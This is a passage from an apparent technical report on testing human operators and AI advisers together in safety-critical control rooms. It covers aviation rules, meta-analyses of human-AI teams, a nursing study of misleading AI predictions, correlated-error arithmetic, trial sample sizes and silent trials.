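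Aviation is developing its own rules. EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 offers technical guidance in line with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* explains that the proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but not yet reinforcement learning. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to write this general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. In the 2024 edition of its separate concept paper, which is guidance and not law, EASA lists managing shared authority between people and AI among the main challenges addressed.

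In the United States, the FAA's clearest position on disagreements concerns TCAS. Its 2008 notice to airlines, "Fly the RA", repeats that pilots should always follow the system's advice and recommends that training include the Überlingen scenario. This guidance applies to one well-understood system, not to AI that learns. The operator review planned for the Siemens Energy project doesn't bind other grid companies.

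## Testing the operator and the AI together

Giving operators the final decision protects a network only if they notice bad advice in time to reject it. A company that relies on this safeguard needs evidence of how its operators decide when using the AI, which testing the operators and the AI separately doesn't provide. Many experiments have tested people and AI together, but few took place in control rooms.

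### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from classifying birds to spotting fake hotel reviews, so the paper converts each result to an *effect size* (*g*), the difference in average performance divided by the typical spread of results. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

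On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23), so there was no complementarity on average. The second comparison varied a lot between kinds of experiment:

| Experiments | Team compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |
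| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |

One of the studies illustrates the last two rows. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, operators are most likely to improve decisions where they are still better than the AI, and their review helps less as the AI overtakes them.

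The comparison is slightly biased against teams, because it uses the score of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was higher in that experiment, and a high score is partly luck. Many participants were also students or online workers with no training in the task. But in more than 95% of cases, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to AI-assisted human control. Only three experiments divided the task between person and AI in advance.

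In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. They report 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35, from the 171 results that allowed the comparison). Teams that divided the work did better on both measures. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas in the 2024 analysis they had made no significant difference. The researchers call these patterns exploratory, since experiments with a division of labour may differ in other ways too. They also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

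The right comparison depends on what the company is deciding. If it must keep an operator in charge and is deciding whether to install an AI, it should compare the team with the operator alone. If it is considering letting the AI act by itself in some emergencies, it should compare the team with the AI alone. In either comparison, the team can score better on average because it does slightly better on ordinary days, even if it fails in a storm.

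### Good advice and bad advice

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, designed an experiment to expose this kind of failure. They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten historical intensive-care cases and rate their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. The three describe the study in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Participants saw the patient's data in one of four forms:

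- without any AI;
- with an AI's percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency attention;
- with AI annotations that highlighted the relevant data;
- with both the percentage and the annotations.

Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages express the change in participants' concern as a share of the gap between their ratings of emergency and non-emergency patients without AI. If that gap is 4 points, a 100% loss means roughly that a misleading prediction lowers concern about an emergency patient by 4 points, to the level participants would normally give a patient in no danger.

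Tested separately, the nurses and the AI would have looked like a good team, because the nurses easily handled some cases that the AI struggled with. But when participants saw the AI's wrong prediction, they got those easy cases wrong too. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Annotations shown without the prediction had a similar but weaker effect.

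An average would have hidden most of this. Suppose an AI's predictions are excellent in 95% of cases, improving performance by 60% each time, and very misleading in the other 5%, worsening it by 108% each time. Performance still improves by 52% on average, and the average would turn negative only if the AI misled people in more than a third of cases.

Morey and his colleagues therefore recommend *joint activity testing*, which they have been developing since 2020. Testers have people work with the AI on cases of increasing difficulty, including cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and report the results for each separately. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes graphs of the team's performance against difficulty, which show whether it declines gradually or collapses. For the overload at 14:40, a test might look like this:

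| AI's advice | What the plan does | What the testers record |
|---|---|---|
| Good | clears the overload and complies with the N-1 rule | how long the operator takes to accept it |
| Mediocre | complies, but with almost no margin if the forecast is slightly wrong | whether the operator notices and keeps a fallback |
| Bad | switches in a substation where a crew is working | whether the operator rejects it while redispatch is still possible |

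Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* says that the method is meant to support predictions about situations nobody has tested. This is reasonable when the new situation only increases a difficulty that has already been tested. If operators catch fewer bad plans as the number of simultaneous alarms rises from 5 to 20, they will probably catch fewer still at 40. But those results can't predict a failure with a different cause, such as a lost data feed that leaves an old plan on the screen.

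Control rooms, like nursing, need to test how people respond to bad advice, but the size of the collapse in the nursing study is less likely to carry over. Most participants were undergraduates, and they all rated cases from records, with no simulator to run or colleague to call. Grid operators have both, and they know their network. But an operator with ten minutes to decide may not use either, and Morey and his colleagues report that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. A control room therefore can't assume that its operators would do better, but a few days of simulator sessions would give it a first indication of whether they do.

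### Why separate tests mislead

Suppose separate tests find that the AI errs in 1% of cases and that the operator, working alone, also errs in 1%. Suppose also that a bad plan goes ahead only when both are wrong. The two rates can be multiplied only if the errors are independent, which would give 0.01%, or one bad plan in 10,000 cases.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, defends imperfect AI in laboratories by calculating that if a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%, both miss only 6% (20% × 30%). Radpour is right that an AI that misses 30% of hazards may still be worth having, so companies should judge it by what it adds to the person. But the two accuracy figures alone don't establish the 6%. If the AI misses every hazard that the researcher misses, the two together still miss 20%, the same as the researcher alone.

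Multiplying is correct only if the errors are independent. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) makes a similar assumption in its mathematical model but calls it idealised, because it requires that neither the person nor the AI sees the other's answer. In fact, errors can be related even then. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, write the chance that both fail as

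*P(both fail) = P(AI fails) × P(operator fails) + covariance*

The covariance is positive if the AI and the operator tend to find the same cases hard. Suppose 10% of cases are hard, and each errs in 9.1% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Each still errs in 1% of cases overall. They both err in about 0.083% of cases (0.1 × 9.1% × 9.1%, plus a negligible amount from the easy cases). That is about eight times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent, although neither has influenced the other.

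In a control room the operator usually does see the AI's advice, which can matter far more. If operators miss 80% of the AI's errors, bad plans from the AI get through in 1% × 80% = 0.8% of cases, 80 times the independent figure. Operators can also go wrong when the AI is right, by rejecting a good plan and choosing a bad one. Strigini and colleagues' second model covers both:

*team's error rate = P(AI wrong) × P(operator wrong, if AI wrong) + P(AI right) × P(operator wrong, if AI right)*

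If operators turn good advice into a bad decision in 0.3% of cases, and bad advice leads to a bad decision in another 0.8%, the total error rate is 1.1%. The operator alone erred in 1% of cases, so adding the AI would have raised the control room's error rate slightly, when the company had expected it to fall to one in 10,000.

Radpour accepts that correlated errors are the most dangerous kind, but expects them to be uncommon when the AI only advises or double-checks. There is some evidence against this expectation from breast screening, where a computer tool marked areas of an X-ray for a film reader to examine. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 film readers 60 cases. Of these, 30 had cancer, and the cases were chosen so that the tool had missed 20 of the cancers. The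 readers were told to look at the films before looking at the computer's marks. On average, they identified only 52% of the cancers.

The cancers might have been hard to see, so the researchers showed the same films to 19 other readers without the tool. Those readers found significantly more, and the difference was greatest for the cancers the tool had missed. The researchers planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, and some of the difference may come from the readers themselves. Still, the tool was the kind of double-check Radpour has in mind, and trained professionals apparently treated the lack of a warning as evidence that there was no cancer.

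### Thirty thousand trials

Testing the operator and the AI together avoids the false multiplication, but it takes a long time to show that failures are rare. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To rule out a rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%, which requires approximately

*n = 3 / p*

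To show with 95% confidence that the operator and the AI together have a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, testers need 30,000 trials without a failure. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* gives the same number, and 46,000 for 99% confidence.

At 20 trials an hour, 30,000 trials take 1,500 operator-hours, close to a year's work for one person. That pace allows only three minutes a trial, but the simulator check in the running example takes six. At 15 minutes a trial, the test takes 7,500 operator-hours. In live operation, with three serious proposals a day, it would take more than 27 years. If one failure occurs, the company needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

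The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real operation and that nothing changes during them, so strictly, the count restarts with each new version of the AI. Engineers have known about this problem in ordinary software for decades. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective by Littlewood and Strigini, notes that every kind of evidence available before a system goes into service reaches its limits as the reliability requirement becomes stricter. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

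A company can reduce the work by testing the parts of Strigini and colleagues' formula separately. In most of the 30,000 trials, the AI would be right and the operator would only confirm good advice. The company can instead run the AI alone through thousands of simulated cases overnight, and use operators only for cases in which the advice is wrong. Suppose such tests show that operators miss at most 20% of the AI's errors. The AI may then err at most once in 2,000 cases if bad advice is to get through no more than once in 10,000. Running 6,000 automated cases without an error would be enough to show that the AI meets this limit.

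The operators' part takes longer. Estimating a miss rate near 20% to within 5 percentage points takes about 246 cases with wrong advice. These have to be mixed with cases where the advice is right, because operators will soon stop trusting advice that is always wrong. If the advice is wrong in one case in ten, the company needs 2,460 cases, or 615 hours at 15 minutes each. That is a lot for one control room but feasible for several companies that use the same tool.

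This approach has weaknesses of its own. If the AI makes no errors in 6,000 runs, the testers have to invent wrong advice or take it from an earlier version, and the AI's real errors may be harder to spot. If a plan is wrong only because of a crew missing from the simulator's data, the simulator won't count it as wrong. One wrong proposal in ten is also far more than operators would see in service. Strigini and colleagues warn of the same problem in breast screening trials, where the share of women with cancer is much higher than the less than 1% found in actual screening. People who expect errors look harder for them, so operators probably miss a larger share of errors in service than in the trials. The company also has to measure how often operators spoil good advice, which is easier because the advice is good in most of the trials.

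### What AI4REALNET measures

AI4REALNET has written a common test protocol for power, rail and air traffic, with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. Programs simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures during the scenarios, and testers measure how well the system recovers. Other indicators cover workload, trust, user experience and longer-term effects on the people involved. The protocol is much broader than the survival scores that developers of grid agents normally use. Recovery is particularly useful to measure because a team that makes a mistake and repairs it within five minutes may be safer than one that rarely errs but can't recover.

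A long list of indicators makes it easy to find an apparent benefit. Even if an AI made no difference, about three of 62 independent indicators would show a "significant" difference by chance at the usual 5% level. Some indicators are also ambiguous, such as high trust, which is good if the AI is right but was the problem in the nursing experiment. A company that uses the protocol should name its main indicator in advance. The best candidate is the share of wrong proposals that operators reject while they still have another option.

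The project's account of its work up to September 2025 contains technical results, including a program trained by imitation that outperformed programs trained by reinforcement learning, but no results from trials with operators. In *AINETUS*, a presentation from early 2026, the project's coordinator, Bessa, says the partners planned to bring the components together at RTE, the French grid company, in April 2026 and to release further versions of the software in September 2026 and March 2027. One component predicts when a grid agent is about to fail. Besides warning operators, it could help testers find realistic cases of bad advice.

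### Operators who change during the trial

Most experiments on AI advice treat the operator's first decision with the AI and the hundredth as the same thing. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with how people adapt. They define four effects that a trial should separate. In the following invented example, a company compares four groups of operators in the sixth month of a trial:

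| Operators in month six | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never had the AI | 90% |
| Use it for the first time | 95% |
| Have had it from the start | 92% |
| Had it until now and have just lost it | 86% |

The *immediate effect* of the AI is 95 − 90 = +5 percentage points. The *habituation effect*, which comes from operators getting used to the AI, is 92 − 95 = −3 points, perhaps because they have begun to accept its advice without checking. The two add up to the *global effect*, 92 − 90 = +2 points, which is what the company gains from using the AI all the time. The *skilling effect*, which compares operators who have lost the AI with those who never had it, is 86 − 90 = −4 points, so six months with the AI have made operators worse at working alone.

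A one-day trial would show only the 5 points. If there were instead a loss at first and a gain after some months, a one-day trial might lead the company to reject a useful tool. In that case, Wang and Baiocchi advise letting people get through the awkward period in realistic training before they use the AI on real decisions.

Many trials randomize, case by case, whether the operator sees the AI's advice. The same operator may therefore use the AI at 14:00 and work without it at 15:00. In the example, a trial long enough for both habits and skills to change fully would compare 92% with 86% and report a gain of 6 points, three times the real one, because using the AI had made the operators worse at working without it.

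Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* design instead. Some operators have the AI throughout, some never have it, some get it at different times, and some begin with it and lose it at different times. From the second period on, there are operators in all four situations. Six monthly periods give 12 different schedules, so the trial needs at least 12 operators, and many more for reliable estimates. A control room with five operators can't run it alone, but several companies could run it together.

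The design also assumes that what one operator sees doesn't affect another's decisions. In a control room, operators share shifts, hand over to each other and talk about the AI, so someone assigned to work without it may still learn from colleagues how it behaves. Assigning whole control rooms to each schedule would reduce this problem but require even more participants. A smaller company might do better to measure only the last of the four effects, by withdrawing the AI from a few operators for a simulator session each quarter.

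### Simulators, silent trials and incident records

A simulator is the only acceptable place to test whether operators catch dangerous advice from the AI, because the advice can't hurt anyone there. Testers can also simulate emergencies that might happen once in ten years in a real control room. However, they learn little about how often these emergencies occur, and scenario designers can include only failures they have thought of. Operators also know they are being tested, which probably makes them more alert than they would be at the end of a quiet night shift.

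In a silent trial, the AI runs on live data and records what it would have recommended, without showing operators. The company learns how the AI performs with real forecasts and faults, and with missing facts. By checking the recommendations against maintenance records, the company can also count how often the AI would have switched in an occupied substation. A year with three serious proposals a day gives 1,095 cases. If none is wrong, the company can rule out an AI error rate above about 0.27%, which is useful but still 27 times the one in 10,000 from the earlier calculation.

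In a silent trial, operators don't see the AI's recommendations, so the trial provides no evidence about joint decisions. If operators see the recommendations but can ignore them, the company can observe how they use the AI under real conditions, but it won't know what they would have done without it unless they record their own plan first. NESO's plan to run AI tools alongside its control room could produce either kind of evidence, depending on whether operators see the output. A sensible order would be to run the AI silently first, use its errors as test cases in the simulator, and show operators its advice in live operation only if they catch enough of those errors.

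Incident records can reveal failures that neither method would find. Few scenario designers would have put everything that went wrong at Überlingen into one exercise. But the earlier near-collision over Japan had already shown that a controller and TCAS could contradict each other, which was the central problem. A single such report is enough to justify changing a rule, though it can't establish how often the problem occurs.

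To estimate a rate, a company also needs to know how many times things went right. Ten reports of bad advice a year could come from an AI that errs ten times and is always caught, or from one that errs 50 times but is caught only a fifth of the time. The company can tell these apart by re-examining a random sample of accepted plans. Suppose operators accept 1,000 plans a year and reviewers check 200 of them. If 8 of those broke the N-1 rule, about 40 bad plans probably got through, even if no line failed and nobody filed a report.
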